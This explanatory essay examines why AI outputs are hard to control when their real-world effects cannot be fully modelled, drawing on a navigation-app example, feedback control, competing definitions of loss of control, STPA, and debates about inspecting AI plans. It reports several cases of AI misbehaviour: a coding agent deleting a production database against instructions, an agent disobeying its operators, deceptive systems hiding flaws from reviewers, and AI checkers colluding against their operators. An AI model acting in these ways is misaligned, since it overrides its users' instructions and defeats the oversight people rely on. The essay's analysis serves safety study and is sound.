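# Why controlling AI outputs is hard when their real-world effects cannot be fully modelled

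## How an AI output becomes a real-world effect

An AI system produces outputs such as text, computer code, a design for a machine part, or a command to a motor. An output changes nothing until something acts on it, such as a person who reads it and makes a decision or another program that runs it. What happens next depends on the environment, which is everything outside the AI system through which its outputs take effect, including people and institutions. An effect is any change in the environment that an output causes, intended or not.

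Keeping such effects within bounds requires some world model, a representation of the environment used to predict how it will respond. This may be an engineer's mental model, a simulation program or part of the AI system itself. No world model is complete, so any output may have unmodelled effects, which the model in use does not represent. Researchers disagree about whether this makes AI systems hard or impossible to control, partly because they treat several different claims as one.

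### One recommendation, followed through a city

Suppose that most drivers in a hypothetical city use the same route-recommending app, which aims to minimise each user's travel time. At ten past eight on a weekday morning, a lane closes on the ring road. The app shows one driver a detour along Mill Street, a residential street with a school, and estimates that it will save six minutes. The detour and the estimate are the app's output. Anyone can check every turn, and the estimate is right for the traffic at the moment the app computed it.

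A driver may ignore a route recommendation. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in evacuations, where a planner can tell residents which road to take but cannot make them take it. People who doubt the guidance take roads they know, and a slow detour may make them less willing to follow the next recommendation. Predicting the effect of a recommendation therefore requires predicting how many people will follow it.

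Suppose two thousand drivers receive the Mill Street advice within fifteen minutes and half of them take it. The street fills up, and the six-minute saving disappears. The queue at the far end of the street blocks a junction, and bus passengers who have never opened the app arrive late. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) uses a very similar example to introduce predictions that change what they predict. In that example, drivers leaving a concert all take the road that the navigation system rates fastest, and their traffic makes it no longer the fastest.

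Mill Street also gets louder. The app collects the positions and speeds of phones, which don't measure noise, so the noise is an unmodelled effect. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists others: pollution, wear on roads not planned for through traffic, danger outside schools and jams that hinder access to hospitals. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*, many mayors and traffic managers thought the best remedy was for the apps to suggest only highways and main roads.

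That night the developers add the morning's traffic records to the app's training data. The records show that Mill Street was slow and the ring road recovered quickly, both partly because of the app's recommendation. They don't show what the traffic would have been like without it. *Social Physics* (2026) describes navigation systems, among others, as large-scale interventions that often have no untreated control group. Guo and colleagues point out a subtler gap in the record, which is that when the app recommends the route a driver would have chosen anyway, the record cannot show whether the driver was following advice.

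The side-street part of this story is less realistic than it may seem, at least as a general rule. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues fed routes from real navigation services into traffic simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, and raised the share of vehicles following them from zero to 100%. Traffic moved mostly towards highways and major arterial roads, which make up about 6% of the network. In Florence, these roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from roughly 18% to 36%. In heavy traffic, total emissions fell when few drivers used the services, but for many services this benefit shrank or reversed as more drivers joined. With Bing Maps in Rome, emissions were lowest at 20% adoption, and at higher rates they rose to as much as 9% above the level with no navigation service.

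Side effects can also be good. In *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026), a simulation of the Swiss village of Schattdorf, rerouting lowered residents' exposure to nitrogen dioxide, and rerouting 5% of vehicles in each six-minute interval achieved most of the reduction. That was a single run in one village with several parallel roads, so it shows only that the effect can be either good or bad. Still, together with the Italian results, it makes it hard to certify a routing app in advance. A city could test the app at 20% adoption, approve it, and find it harmful at 80% even though its code had not changed.

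Navigation apps also make congested road networks harder for governments to understand and predict, because the apps now manage traffic themselves. Partly for this reason, Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane built a simulator for the San Francisco Bay Area's 19 million daily vehicle trips, described in *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022).

### The claim and its older root

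The best-known statement of the general problem is item 29 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). The list, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, gives reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most tasks that people can. Yudkowsky writes that an AGI's outputs pass through a "huge, not-fully-known-to-us domain", the real world, before they produce the results that matter, so nobody can tell by inspecting an output whether those results will be good. The main reason that neighbouring items give for this is that an AGI would know things its inspectors do not.

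The Mill Street case suggests that an AI's superior knowledge is only part of the problem. The app is no smarter than a traffic planner and its output is easy to understand, yet the people who might check it still miss its effects. Some of the difficulty comes from the environment and already exists. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose varying degrees of control through the behaviour of AI far less capable than a superintelligence. An AGI would add a further problem, because its outputs would themselves be hard to understand.

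Yudkowsky's claim is about what people are on course to solve in practice, in time, and on the first attempt that matters. He states in the preface to the list that he is not arguing that safe AGI is impossible in principle.

Sixty years earlier, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had worried about the same gap between a machine and its operators, which he attributed mainly to a difference in speed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, discussed checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He allowed that people might eventually understand everything such machines do. But people understand the machines' actions much more slowly than the machines perform them, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after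 it is relevant".

Wiener warned about missing information as well as slowness. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity runs without malfunctioning, but it bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

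Wiener concluded from this that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the data to intervene before it finishes, its owners had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. People need much less foresight when they can see results and intervene along the way, and control engineering rests largely on that fact.

### A timer and a thermostat

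One of the two basic ways to heat a room to 20 degrees is to put the heater on a timer. *Energy Audit of Building Systems* (Krarti, 2020) gives this as an example of open-loop control, which fixes its actions in advance and does not measure their results. Someone works out that two hours of heating each morning is enough on an ordinary winter day, and the heater runs for two hours regardless of the temperature. A hard frost or an open window is a disturbance, an influence from the environment that pushes the room away from the desired range, and the timer does not adjust for it.

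A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and then measures again. This repeating loop of measurement and correction is called feedback control. The thermostat responds to the cold without any information about its cause, such as an open window or the weather.

Some arithmetic shows how much forecasting this can replace. Let a room lose heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air outside, with *k* units of power needed for each degree of difference. Someone expects 5 degrees outdoors and fixes the heater at 15*k* units, enough to hold the room at 20. The night turns out to be −5. The room settles at 10 degrees, and the whole ten-degree error in the forecast has passed into the room. Now let the heater add *K* units of power for every degree by which the room falls short. If the forecast is wrong by *d* degrees, the room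 settles at a distance from its target of

*d* × *k* / (*k* + *K*).

With *K* nine times as large as *k*, the room is one degree short, at 19, even though the forecast is just as inaccurate as before. The University of Sheffield's *Introduction to feedback* similarly describes feedback as a way to get the outputs one wants despite things one does not know and cannot model or predict.

Feedback works only if the heater is strong enough, the correction comes soon enough, and the sensor measures the thing that matters. A thermostat that measures only temperature can hold a room at 20 degrees while a faulty furnace fills it with carbon monoxide. Similarly, the route app can measure travel times on Mill Street and redirect drivers when the street slows, which is feedback control, but it runs open-loop for noise because it receives no noise measurements. Whether an AI system operates under feedback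 therefore has to be checked separately for each effect.

### Five steps, and what can be missing from each

Remmelt Ellen, who argues that nobody could keep AGI safe in the long run, divided control into five steps in 2023. Applied to the route app, they look like this:

1. Detect signals from the environment through sensors. The app receives the speeds of phones and no signal at all about noise.
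2. Model the environment on the basis of those signals. The app's map may hold Mill Street's length and speed limit but have no place for the hours at which children cross.
3. Simulate how effects would spread through the modelled environment. The app may work out one driver's journey and leave out the thousand others who follow the same advice.
4. Compare the expected effects with reference values that stand for human safety. Nobody may have settled how many minutes of commuting time justify a dangerous school crossing.
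5. Correct the effects by acting on the environment. No new recommendation removes the cars already queuing in Mill Street.

Ellen holds that the gaps multiply from step to step. If each of the five steps dealt properly with 90% of the relevant effects, independently of the others, only about 59% would get through all five. These percentages are made up, but multiplying them is plausible for an effect that has to pass every step.

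A thermostat doesn't fit this picture well, because it controls the temperature while barely modelling anything and simulating nothing. Chin and colleagues describe the loop with three functions (sensing, decision-making and intervention), and the decision can be as simple as a single comparison. So a controller with a poor world model can still work if its sensors detect the result and correction follows quickly. Missing detection is more serious, because noise that no sensor registers never reaches the comparison step, however good the rest of the loop is. Chin and colleagues add that sensing is partial in nearly all real settings, so the controller's goal has to determine what is worth measuring.

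An AGI would have far more effects to manage than a thermostat, so the comparison with a heater is limited. Ellen accepts that every method of control is incomplete. On this account, the question is whether at least as much control is possible as is necessary.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

Much of the debate conflates three claims: that nobody can predict all the effects of an AI system's outputs, that nobody can therefore control those effects well enough, and that catastrophe will follow.

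Unpredictability is the easiest of these claims to accept. The simulations of navigation services support it even for a simple kind of output in a well-mapped environment. But unpredictability does not by itself make control inadequate, as the example of the room at 19 degrees shows. To conclude that control is inadequate, one must also show that some important effects go unmeasured, appear too late, or overpower any available correction, and specify how much control would be enough. These additional claims may well hold for some AI systems but not others. Prediction does not guarantee control either, since Wiener's driver may see the wall clearly and still be unable to stop in time.

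Inadequate control can cause harm that falls well short of catastrophe. If the city cannot keep Mill Street quiet, people there sleep badly and someone may get hurt at the school crossing, but the city can still close the street to through traffic next month. Catastrophe requires effects that are very large and leave no chance to recover. Yudkowsky supplies that premise elsewhere in the list, where he attributes most of the danger to the need to succeed on the first critical try, since a failure that kills everyone allows no second one. He expects that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. Ellen relies on a different premise, that the uncontrolled effects of self-sustaining machinery would build up until humans could no longer survive. Neither premise follows from the fact that the world is too complicated to model.

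## What it means to control an AI system

Whether anyone controls the route app depends on what counts as control. Its developers can rewrite it or switch it off, but the people of Mill Street still cannot get a quiet morning. Some definitions of control concern the AI system's behaviour, and others concern the state of the world it acts on. A proof that nobody can control an AI system in one of these senses may not apply to the other.

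The same ambiguity exists outside AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a usable definition in other dangerous industries but found many different ones. For a car, loss of control means a rotation that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

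### Control of the system's behaviour

Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car takes the words almost literally and brakes at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives on to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

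The passenger gives up more authority at each step from explicit to delegated control, and benefits only if the car has better judgement. Yampolskiy argues that no point on this scale offers both control and safety. A machine that obeys people is unsafe because they give malicious and contradictory orders, while a machine that decides everything for them may keep them safe but is no longer under their control. The argument is convincing for the two ends of the scale, but implicit and aligned control are compromises. Whether they are good enough depends on how often the car misinterprets what the passenger wants and what happens when it does.

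Complete explicit control is logically impossible because no machine can fully obey the order "disobey me". This limit has little practical importance for a self-driving car, since its passengers do not need to give that order.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) builds on Yampolskiy's types of control and defines loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, so that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. However, steering does not always require prediction. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room near a set temperature without predicting how the temperature will change.

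Uuk and colleagues also distinguish control from alignment, which they define as a system robustly pursuing the objectives its developers intend. An aligned system stays controllable, but developers might also control a misaligned one with enough safeguards. They reviewed 19 studies on systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". The review covered only systems that seek power and resist correction, and excluded those that are merely unpredictable, such as the route app.

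Official definitions of "loss of control" differ on whether people must be unable to regain control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The 2025 International AI Safety Report reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues describe a coding system that deleted an entire production database although its users had told it to change nothing. The users had failed to direct it reliably, which is enough under the Code, but they easily regained control, so the incident does not meet the Report's definition. The definition in a bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal is broader still, and includes AI systems that behave unpredictably in ways harmful to humanity.

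Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control instead of one definition. "Deviation" covers events that do less than about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control is worse, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. The scheme is meant to reflect both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, but they used the same damage estimate for both, so in effect it has one dimension. For example, a harm that did little economic damage would count as a deviation even if nobody could ever stop it.

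Debates about autonomous weapons usually use the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) describe this as people understanding how the system decides, being able to intervene effectively, and being able to trace responsibility for the result to a person. They acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted. They would also match human authority to the risk of the task, so that an AI system handles routine data entry alone but only assists in surgery. That works less well when the risk comes from the number of tasks, since a thousand detours down Mill Street block a junction even though each one is routine.

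### Control of the state of the world

The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), quoted in Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023), gives a much more general definition. It defines a system as any non-empty part of the universe. System A controls system B if A can influence B to achieve A's desired subset of B's state space, the set of all conditions B could be in. For a heated room, the state might be the temperature and the desired subset everything from 19 to 21 degrees. A does not have to pick one exact state or know how B works inside.

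B can be anything, including a street or the Earth's atmosphere, so this definition covers control of behaviour as a special case, in which A is a programmer and B is an AI system. We can't say whether something is controlled until we know who A is, what B is and which states A wants. The definition also doesn't specify how reliably A must get B into those states or how long B must stay there, so someone who gets the room to 20 degrees once, by luck, and only for a minute has arguably met it.

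Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. Success also must not depend on chance, so winning the lottery does not count as control.

They set out four requirements, using a delivery company as their recurring example. The company must be able to set goals and change them. If snow closes a road, it must be free to reroute the parcels or promise a later date, or it will keep pursuing a goal it can no longer reach. It needs a working control loop, which means finding out whether parcels arrive and acting when they don't. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in its environment, a condition called requisite variety in cybernetics.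 Capacity that goes unused does not count, such as vans that managers would never agree to send out.

The remaining requirement is that the goals of the parts sufficiently match those of the whole. Suppose the company pays a bonus for delivering every parcel and counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans it at the right address. A driver can then scan a parcel there, keep it and collect the bonus. Stricter rules might prevent this, but they would also leave honest drivers less room to improvise when a road closes. Chin and colleagues consider this tension between matching goals and keeping capacity common wherever one organisation works through others.

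Under their framework, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, a possibility that definitions of behaviour tend to hide. They describe courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals swamped with fake submissions. The judges can no longer reliably do what they did before, even though no AI system runs the court or needs to be pursuing any goal there. In an older case, two Amazon booksellers' automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. The sellers didn't want a price at which nobody would buy, but they ended up with one without either program having taken charge of anything.

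This definition is so wide that even a lorry that skids and recovers counts as a loss of control, as Chin and colleagues accept. They stress that one must always say who lost control and at what level. When a lorry skids off the road, the driver has lost control of it, but the company can still send another.

A more awkward problem is that they let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". A city that gives up on quiet streets and aims only for passable ones has nominally regained control. They do count replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure, which rules out the worst cases, but someone still has to judge which goals were worth keeping.

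The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, would reject this whole approach. They hold that outsiders can only disturb a political system, never command it, and that controlling one is a fantasy. Chin and colleagues reply that these critics recommend watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions, which is very close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. A shepherd with a dog likewise moves the flock without directing every sheep. Chin and colleagues seem right on this point, since without some such notion of control we could not distinguish a government that can usually reach its aims from one that cannot.

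### Keeping a system within safety constraints

Safety engineers work with a narrower kind of goal, a list of things that must not happen. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson set out in a 2012 book, a system is safe while it stays within stated bounds, called safety constraints. Control means enforcing these constraints, and accidents result from failures to enforce them.

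The associated method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts with the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them. Analysts then draw the control structure, which shows who controls what, through which actions and with what feedback. Next they look for unsafe control actions, where a controller fails to act when necessary, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time, or continues an action for too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out why each might happen.

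*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a hypothetical intelligence agency. An AI agent reads the chats of suspected terrorists and flags any bomb plot to a human intelligence officer. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is a plot that nobody has identified. The controllers are human operators, who check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the agent's flags with information from elsewhere. If the agent seems to perform poorly, they can update it, change the terms it looks for or take it out of service.

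The operators base all these decisions on their understanding of how the monitoring system works, which STPA calls a process model. Suppose the suspects adopt a new code. The agent keeps flagging the kind of language it learned to recognise. The operators still believe that the agent catches most plots, so they leave it running unchanged, which is an unsafe control action. Barrett and colleagues note that a control loop can produce an unsafe action because of conditions around it, even when every component operates properly.

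Random sampling would offer limited protection. If operators read a random 1% of unflagged messages and the plot takes up 20 messages, they have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of seeing at least one. An operator who doesn't know the code might well mistake that message for small talk.

Another scenario from Barrett and colleagues shows that obeying operators can make a system less safe. The operators tell the agent to flag every chat containing a certain word. The agent learns that this would overwhelm the intelligence officers with false alarms, and does not comply. The operators notice and force the change through, which makes it more likely that a real plot will be missed. By the EU Code's standard, the operators regained control after having trouble directing the agent, but by STAMP's standard, their correction moved the system closer to the hazard. This does not make disobedience a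 good design principle, because operators usually cannot tell an agent that knows better from one that is wrong or deceptive. Barrett and colleagues also describe scenarios in which the agent is wrong or deceptive.

STPA helps with the problem of unmodelled effects because it works backwards from a loss, so analysts do not need a complete list of everything an AI system might cause. But they will not look for the causes of a loss that nobody has thought to name. Barrett and colleagues say that no hazard analysis, including theirs, is guaranteed to find every pathway, and they leave open whether the method applies to AGI. If designers cannot draw any effective control structure for a planned system, they may at least learn that they should not build it.

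### What the designer intended, and everything else

In 2024, Will Petillo, who has written several explanations of Ellen's position, drew a related distinction between making a system do what its designer intended and the much larger task of governing its wider consequences, including those the designer never considered.

Petillo uses jet aircraft as an example. Engineers have mostly succeeded in preventing crashes, but they have put comparatively little effort into preventing the harm jets do to the rest of society or steering the technology to serve society better. Some of the consequences of jets, such as their military uses, have probably influenced what engineers later designed.

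The example answers the common objection that engineers already run very complicated systems with low failure rates and that an AGI should manage even better. A low crash rate is good evidence that people can make aircraft fly as intended, but not that anyone governs the wider effects of flying. The comparison does not entirely favour Petillo, though, because people do govern some of those effects, one at a time. Airports restrict night flights, and regulators limit aircraft noise. Petillo expects such efforts to fall short for AGI, because evolutionary pressures would exploit whatever the controls missed.

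### The definitions applied to Mill Street

The definitions give different answers about the app on the morning of the traffic jam.

| Definition | Was the route app under control? |
|---|---|
| Explicit control | Yes. Drivers asked for the quickest route and the app gave the quickest one at that moment. |
| Aligned control | For some drivers. Others would rather have lost six minutes than driven past a school at ten past eight. |
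| EU Code of Practice | Yes. The developers could direct, modify or shut down the app. |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | Yes. The app never left its developers' control, let alone for good. |
| Meaningful human control | Doubtful. Planners could understand the detour, but responsibility for the jam falls on a thousand drivers and a company at once. |
| Influence towards desired states | The developers controlled the app. The city did not control the noise on Mill Street. |
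| Setting and achieving goals | Residents lost control of their quiet and drivers of their six minutes. Nobody gained what they lost. |
| Safety constraints (STAMP) | No, if the city had limited traffic past the school. If it had set no limit, that omission is the flaw to correct. |
| Petillo's two tasks | The app did what its designers intended, and nobody governed the rest. |

Definitions based on behaviour mostly count the navigation app as controlled because they refer to the people who instruct or own it, and the residents of the street do neither. An app that followed every driver's intentions perfectly could still send a thousand drivers down the same street, because each driver's wish to arrive on time is a separate instruction. Shutting the app down would prove that the developers control it, but it would not clear the cars already in the queue.

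The city can also control traffic on Mill Street without controlling the app. If it puts a barrier across the street, the street will be quieter whatever the app recommends. The barrier works partly because the app cannot remove it and has no reason to try. If an AGI had both the means and a reason to remove such barriers, keeping the world in an acceptable state might well require controlling the AGI's behaviour too, and the two senses of control would be much harder to separate.

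### How much control is necessary

Ellen's test is whether at least as much control is possible as is necessary. The test can't be answered until someone states how far things are allowed to go wrong.

The heater from the earlier example, which feedback held one degree below its target, shows why. If the room is an office where an error of two degrees either way is acceptable, the heater provides more control than necessary. If the room stores a vaccine that spoils when the temperature is off by more than half a degree, the same heater on the same night does not provide enough. Its response would have to be at least 19 times as strong as the heat loss per degree, instead of nine times.

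Ellen's *Limits to Control*, a page of definitions last edited in July 2025, defines AI as safe if the conditions its operations cause stay within the environmental range that humans need to survive. This threshold is deliberately a minimum. It allows a great deal of harm that most people would call unsafe, which makes the claim that AGI cannot meet it harder to prove and more serious if true.

A threshold also needs a period of time. The definitions in *Limits to Control* require safety in perpetuity in theory and over hundreds of years in practice, which makes the test far stricter than it first appears. If each year carries an independent 1% chance that conditions leave the survivable range, the chance of staying within it is 99% for one year but about 5% for 300 years (0.99³⁰⁰). With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance over 300 years is about 74%. Two people could agree on every fact about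 the AI system and still disagree about whether 74% is enough to pass.

Yampolskiy sets the strictest threshold, arguing that there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake. If only zero risk is acceptable, AGI cannot be controlled, because no one has ever had absolute control over anything. Chin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for ordinary companies and governments, without assuming advanced AI. The stakes justify a very demanding threshold, but a threshold of zero would also rule out every alternative that carried some risk of extinction, including a world without AGI, so it cannot show that AGI is worse. Showing that would require a numerical threshold above zero, set over a stated number of years.

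## Checking an output before anyone acts on it

A reviewer who rejects a bad output before anyone acts on it prevents all of its effects. For the route app, a reviewer would look at the Mill Street detour before it appears on two thousand phones. They could confirm in a minute that the detour uses only open roads, but to confirm that it will do no harm, they would need to know what the other drivers, the buses and the schoolchildren are about to do. People who disagree about whether inspection can work often have different kinds of check in mind.

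### Why reading a plan may not reveal its result

Yudkowsky argues against inspection in several items of the list that MIRI published. He first argues that an AGI that is better than people in some domain examines options they would never think of. Its inspectors cannot go through the same possibilities in their heads or foresee every consequence of the one it picks.

Yudkowsky cares most about a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. If people could already carry out such an act, they would not need the AGI for it. The plan must therefore rest on something the AGI has worked out and people have not, even if only that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Without that knowledge, people cannot work out everything the plan will do. Yudkowsky adds that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plans in advance,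 the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. They could not guarantee that they would fully understand the effects of even an equally clever human's plans if that human was trying to fool them.

Yudkowsky's example is an air conditioner shown to people in the thirteenth century. They could check every pipe against a complete and correct design, find no fault, and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design does not include the physics. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases that heat outdoors. The fluid then expands and evaporates indoors, which cools it. Yudkowsky applies this mainly to persuasion. People understand their own minds poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis show, so an AGI might influence its operators by a method they would not recognise even if they saw the plan.

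One weakness of the example is that the smith could switch the machine on and feel the cold air. People can often confirm that a design works without knowing why. But such a trial tests only the effect that someone thought to test. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as coolants around 1930, and the refrigerators cooled as intended, but chemists did not discover until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

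People can also sometimes check an answer they didn't already know. Few people know offhand which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to make 8,051, but once someone suggests 83 and 97, anyone can confirm the answer with a pencil. That multiplication checks a single property stated in advance, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about *all* the results of a plan. Much of the disagreement about inspection depends on whether a reviewer has to establish one such property or all of a plan's results.

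### When checking is easier than producing

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, shares many of Yudkowsky's worries but calls this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, but supporting cases are easy to find. A physics referee can recognise a good theory without being able to invent one, and a customer can measure the speed of a processor that only a few companies could design.

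Christiano also doubts that people will have to check anything as extreme as a pivotal act. He says AI systems could lower the risk by advancing safety research or by demonstrating the danger convincingly. He expects early systems to carry out large projects by combining smaller tasks with shorter feedback loops, at first with many people involved. Reviewers would then check a research paper or a component, which is much easier than checking a pivotal act. Yudkowsky answers that outputs this modest would not stop a less careful developer from building a dangerous AGI a few months later. That is a dispute about strategy, and Christiano could be wrong about it even if he is right about checking.

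Checking an output is most likely to be easier than producing it when someone can say in advance what would count as success and can recognise it on sight. This is much less likely when the reviewer has to rule out every possible flaw. If a security researcher reports a hole in a program and explains how to exploit it, another programmer can usually confirm the report quickly. Confirming that the program has no holes may be harder than writing the program was.

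Even experts who look carefully can miss a flaw for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Kempe's mistake was unintentional, but a deceptive AI system could put one where its reviewers were least likely to look. How well people have checked honest work may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would check that system's output.

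A second AI system could help by searching for flaws, since people would only have to confirm the ones it reported. If it reports none, people still have to decide whether to believe it. Yudkowsky expects very capable AI systems to cooperate with each other against their operators. In one of his examples, a checking system approves another system's dangerous design in return for a share of the gains. This requires the two systems to verify each other's commitments, which is a strong assumption. His argument is also about very capable systems, so it gives no reason to avoid using weaker ones as critics.

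A check can be far easier than the original work and still not be good enough. Suppose a reviewer accepts every sound output and wrongly accepts 1% of the flawed ones. If 10% of the outputs submitted are sound, about 92% of those that pass will be sound. If only one in a thousand is sound, that figure falls to about 9%, even though the reviewer's error rate hasn't changed. Harder problems tend to produce fewer sound answers, so people need better checks where they rely most on the AI system. These figures assume that the flawed outputs are not designed to pass the check.

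### A proof, a software change and a protein

An output is easier to check before anyone acts on it when its result depends less on the environment. The result of a mathematical proof depends on the environment hardly at all, because if the proof is valid, the theorem is true whatever anyone does next.

A computer can check a proof if it is written as code. The proof checker Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check requires no understanding of why the proof works, and it can be applied to an argument that no mathematician would have found.

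When a proof exists only in ordinary prose, readers have to find any mistakes themselves, as Heawood did with Kempe's. When software has checked a proof, people still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this usually takes much less time than reading the proof. The checker establishes only that the theorem is true, not that it is safe to publish. For example, publishing a valid proof that a widely used cipher can be broken could do a great deal of damage.

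Software's effects depend on more of its environment, because a change to a program takes effect through other programs, computers and users. Programmers usually check a change by running tests, which give the program chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of real programming problems, graded AI systems with such tests. Epoch AI (September 2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in AI systems' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test can reject a correct solution if, for example, it requires an error message to have exact wording that the task never specified.

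Tests can also accept bad work, because they cover only a sample of inputs. This is more dangerous than rejecting good work, which wastes effort. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying all of them at a billion per second would take about 585 years. More generally, Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and fails catastrophically on an input outside the set. This shows only that such a system is possible. How likely one is depends on how it was produced, and a system that can recognise tests is a worse case than one with an ordinary bug.

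A change can also pass well-designed tests and then cause trouble outside the program. The route app's code was working correctly on the morning of the Mill Street jam. To be 95% confident that fewer than one morning in a thousand goes badly, the city would need about 3,000 trial mornings in a row without trouble. A computer can run 3,000 software tests in minutes, but the city can run only one trial each morning, so the trials would take more than eight years, and the traffic and the app would have to stay the same throughout.

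The result depends even more on the environment when the output is a protein design. Suppose an AI system designs new proteins to bind to a particular target molecule. Whether a protein binds depends on how it folds and how it behaves among other molecules. Computer predictions of this are imperfect, so someone has to make the proteins and test them. Suppose one design in ten binds.

The laboratory test is probably easier than the design work, so Christiano's comparison may hold here too. But the laboratory could check the output only by acting on it, though on a small scale and where failure did no harm. Under those conditions, a 10% success rate is quite useful. If each design succeeded independently at that rate, making 20 would give about an 88% chance of at least one success. The same rate would be terrible for something that had to work the first time, which is the situation Yudkowsky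 has in mind. A protein that binds in a laboratory may also still be unsafe in a patient, so each later use needs its own tests.

These cases differ in other ways too, so they do not establish a law, but they suggest that asking whether people can check an AI system's output is too broad. People can check some properties of an output by examining it, others only by a contained trial, and some only once it is in use.

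### What "undecidable" means

If human reviewers are too slow or too easily fooled, a program could check the output instead, but computer science shows that this approach has a limit that no amount of skill can overcome.

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that can be applied to many inputs, such as "Is this number prime?" It is decidable if a single procedure finishes and gives the right answer for every input, and undecidable if no such procedure can exist. Undecidability is a property of the problem as a whole, and the question is still easy to answer for many individual inputs.

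The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If someone had written such a program, called *Halt*, a programmer could use it to write another, called *Contrary*. *Contrary* reads the code of any program and runs *Halt* to check whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. If *Halt* outputs yes, *Contrary* runs forever, and if *Halt* outputs no, *Contrary* stops. When *Contrary* is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what *Halt* predicts, so *Halt* cannot always be right.

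### The harming problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to AI in a preprint that became a journal article in 2021. They make a generous assumption at the outset, that people have managed to write down a perfectly reliable set of rules for preventing harm. Their "harming problem" asks, for any program *R* and any input *D*, whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. They prove it undecidable as follows:

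1. Suppose that a program *Harm*(*R*, *D*) always gives the right answer and does no harm in working it out.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that first runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* finishes, carries out *HarmHumans*, a set of instructions that harms people in a finite time.
3. *T* runs in isolation and cannot harm anyone, so *HaltHarm* does harm exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
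4. Ask *Harm* about *HaltHarm*. The answer reveals whether *T* halts on *I*.
5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, *Harm* would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so *Harm* cannot exist.

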